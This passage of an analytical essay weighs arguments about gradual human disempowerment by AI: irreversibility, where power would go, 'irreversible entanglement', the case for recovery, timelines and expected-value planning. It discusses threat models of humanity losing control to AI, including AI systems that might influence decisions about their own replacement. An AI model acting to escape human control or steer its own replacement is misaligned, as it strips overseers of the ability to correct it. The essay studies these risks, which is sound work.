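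This is a better explanation of why a decline might continue than of why nobody could ever reverse it. No state has ever governed without needing people, so no past case can test the claim that the decline would be irreversible. Oil states are only a partial guide, and they differ from one another. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in the government's dependence on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also list as an open research question at what thresholds human influence becomes critically weak. If such thresholds exist, even a smooth decline becomes irreversible once it passes one.

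*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more direct route to irreversibility. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People lose the ability to make those decisions, then the ability to contest them, and the loss becomes irreversible. The endoscopists' lower detection rate after working with AI is some evidence for the loss of skill. But losing skill would only make decisions harder to contest, and the claim of irreversibility requires that contesting them be impossible.

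The competition may begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win the work while their output reflects human values less and less, people could gradually lose influence even while humans still hold every job.

### Who would hold the power instead

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument ask where the power would go. If AI ran the companies, they argue, shareholders would still own them and collect the profits, as many already do with little idea what their companies do. The critics think power would more likely end up with a few rich people or officials. If AI projects left voters hungry, a politician could campaign on feeding them instead of funding the projects. The critics want at least one concrete story in which every step is believable and no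 human ends up in power.

A partial answer is that ownership has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group of owners can lose power to another and leaves open whether all owners could lose it to machines.

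If a small group kept control, AI would not have escaped human control altogether. But Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it. For everyone outside the group, the loss could be just as lasting, especially if the group also had an automated police force.

Another reply is that the trend may be older than AI. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence politicians and public attitudes, and people often complain that other corporations have similar power. If the trend is older, removing AI would not restore all the influence people have lost. But the older trend has been partly reversible. Many countries now tax tobacco heavily and ban smoking in public buildings. The comparison is limited, because tobacco companies always needed human workers and customers.

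A third group of critics assume that engineers will build AI systems that do what their owners want. An owner who disliked the direction of events could then ask the system how to change it, and the system might even help rivals negotiate an agreement. Sceptics answer that people want incompatible things. A manager may want the company to be safe in 20 years but also want to avoid a difficult meeting this week, and a system that helps the manager avoid the meeting is still obeying.

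Companies would still compete even if their AI systems were obedient. Those systems could correctly advise each of two rivals that cutting human checks is in its interest, whatever the other does. Obedient AI would make it much easier for owners to change course, but only after they had agreed to do so.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters recently went on strike for rules on AI. The European Union's stronger protection for workers might also help it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, so a single worldwide decline is less likely than several different paths.

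The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss checks and balances and give reasons why these might fail. The machine-breakers are also weak evidence of reversibility, since the machines stayed and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also does not expect resistance to keep the process smooth, because fear of approaching AI could itself cause a sudden break, with organised conflict between those who depend on AI and those who have lost out to it. Resistance could therefore make a decline easier to reverse but less smooth.

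### When the off switch costs too much

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a more practical reason why people might not take back control. Once AI systems set the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up. Eventually essential services can't run without it, people lose the skills to take over, and switching it off would take away their livelihoods. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement" and compares it to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. Governments would face the same problem with their armed forces, because an army without AI would be no match for one that had it.

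For example, suppose an AI system does 3 units of harm a year and its users look ten years ahead, so they expect 30 units of harm if they stay. Leaving would do them 50 units of harm if the system did all their work, and proportionally less if it did only part. Leaving is therefore the less harmful choice until the system does 60% of the work. Beyond that point they stay, even though the system does no more harm than before and their dependence on it has grown smoothly.

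If the harm doubled to 6 units a year, people would expect 60 units over ten years and would leave even if the system did everything. Entanglement therefore explains why people might put up with a moderately harmful system, but not why they would put up with any amount of harm. They would do that only if leaving were about as bad as the worst the system could do, for example because a city could no longer feed itself without AI.

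A product can become locked in without being the best one available. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Changing it today would mean replacing tracks and trains across the country, however good the new gauge was.

A society can depend on a technology and still control it. No modern country could give up electricity, but governments and companies can still change how they generate it. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 without interrupting the electricity supply, because it had replaced coal one power station at a time. Replacing AI piece by piece would be harder if one system did many connected jobs, or if AI systems could influence decisions about their own replacement.

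### The case for recovery

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time of faster progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

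Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't make their choices easy to reverse. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI may need another ten to undo the change. Some of the delay may also disappear. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to move faster where delays hold up benefits, as in drug testing. They don't rely on delay alone for safety, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

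*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes. If AI could run organisations by itself, slow human organisations would no longer limit the pace of change. The reply also suggests that the essay's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the view is right.

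Chin and colleagues make a more direct case for recovery. They regard partial loss of control as common, as when people miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections. In their view, recovery depends on whether something at a higher level can absorb the failure. On their account, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Even past that sharp threshold, enough lifeboats, launched in time, would probably have saved the passengers.

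The payments company Klarna is one of their AI examples. It replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. But service in unusual cases got much worse, and the chief executive admitted the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. Klarna could do that because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. If every company had made the same choice 20 years earlier, few experienced people would have been left to hire.

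The failures of backup systems also need to have different causes. Suppose a hospital has three AI systems, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on about one day in a million. If all three run on the same model and share its faults, they could fail together on one day in a hundred. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models. They suggest imposing stricter duties on AI companies as society depends on them more, just as regulators already do with the largest banks. They accept that humanity's loss of control might be irreversible in extreme cases.

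### How much time each view allows

A gradual decline need not be slow. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI will eventually outperform people at almost everything, not that its abilities will jump suddenly. But they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to its extinction, with the last people dying by 2050.

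Hendrycks and colleagues think automation could hit entire sectors at once. They also describe a separate, much faster route in which AI fully automates AI research. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they warn that there might be only one chance to get it right. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is ready to take over research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with checkable answers.

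Chin and colleagues don't need to assume any particular speed, because they are describing losses that already happen with today's systems. But recovery does depend on speed. Suppose a team needs three months to repair each serious AI failure and can repair only one at a time. It can keep up with a failure every six months. If failures come every month, it repairs four in a year and has eight left over, and the backlog keeps growing, so the team never fully recovers even though each failure is reversible.

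### Expecting one outcome and preparing for another

In forecasting, the default is the outcome to expect without more specific evidence, but in planning it is the outcome to prepare for. These can differ. For example, a homeowner can expect no fire this year and still buy insurance.

Suppose a cascade has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100 units, and preventing it would take 2 units. The expected loss is 5 units, so prevention saves 3 on average, even if a smooth decline is much more likely. Prevention is worthwhile as long as the chance of a cascade is above 2%.

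For planning, reversibility can matter more than smoothness. A decline that does 10 units of harm a year does 30 in total if it ends after three years and 500 if it lasts 50. If the chance of the longer decline is 10%, the expected harm is 77 units, 50 of them from that unlikely case. Someone who is sure that a decline would be smooth, but not that it would be reversible, still has a good reason to act early.

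The obvious objection to such calculations is that the probabilities are made up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similarly low tolerance for losing control of AI. But the physicists had equations they could trust, whereas nobody has measured the thresholds or couplings that an AI cascade would depend on. An estimate that could be wrong by several percentage points can't show that a risk is below three in a million.

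If the probability of disaster is three in a million, spending 2 units on prevention makes sense only if the disaster would cause a loss of more than about 670,000 units. Human extinction might well be that bad, but then almost any imaginable route to extinction would justify the same spending, even when precautions against one route made another more likely.

Precautions also have to work. If the 2-unit measure only halves the chance of a cascade, it saves 2.5 units and is barely worth buying. If it also adds a 1% chance of some other disaster of the same size, it saves only 1.5 units and is no longer worth buying. Such side effects are a realistic worry. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which might prevent a loss of control or might start a war.

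Refusing to pay for prevention also depends on a guess, because it makes sense only if a cascade is unlikely enough or the measure is ineffective enough. Planners can avoid some of the guesswork by choosing precautions that pay for themselves in ordinary times. Suppose AI outages cost a hospital 1 unit a year, and regular drills without AI halve that cost, saving 2 units over four years. If the drills cost 2 units over the same period, they pay for themselves, and any protection against a cascade or a permanent loss of skills adds no cost. Planners still need to estimate how likely a cascade is when they consider a precaution that would help only in one.
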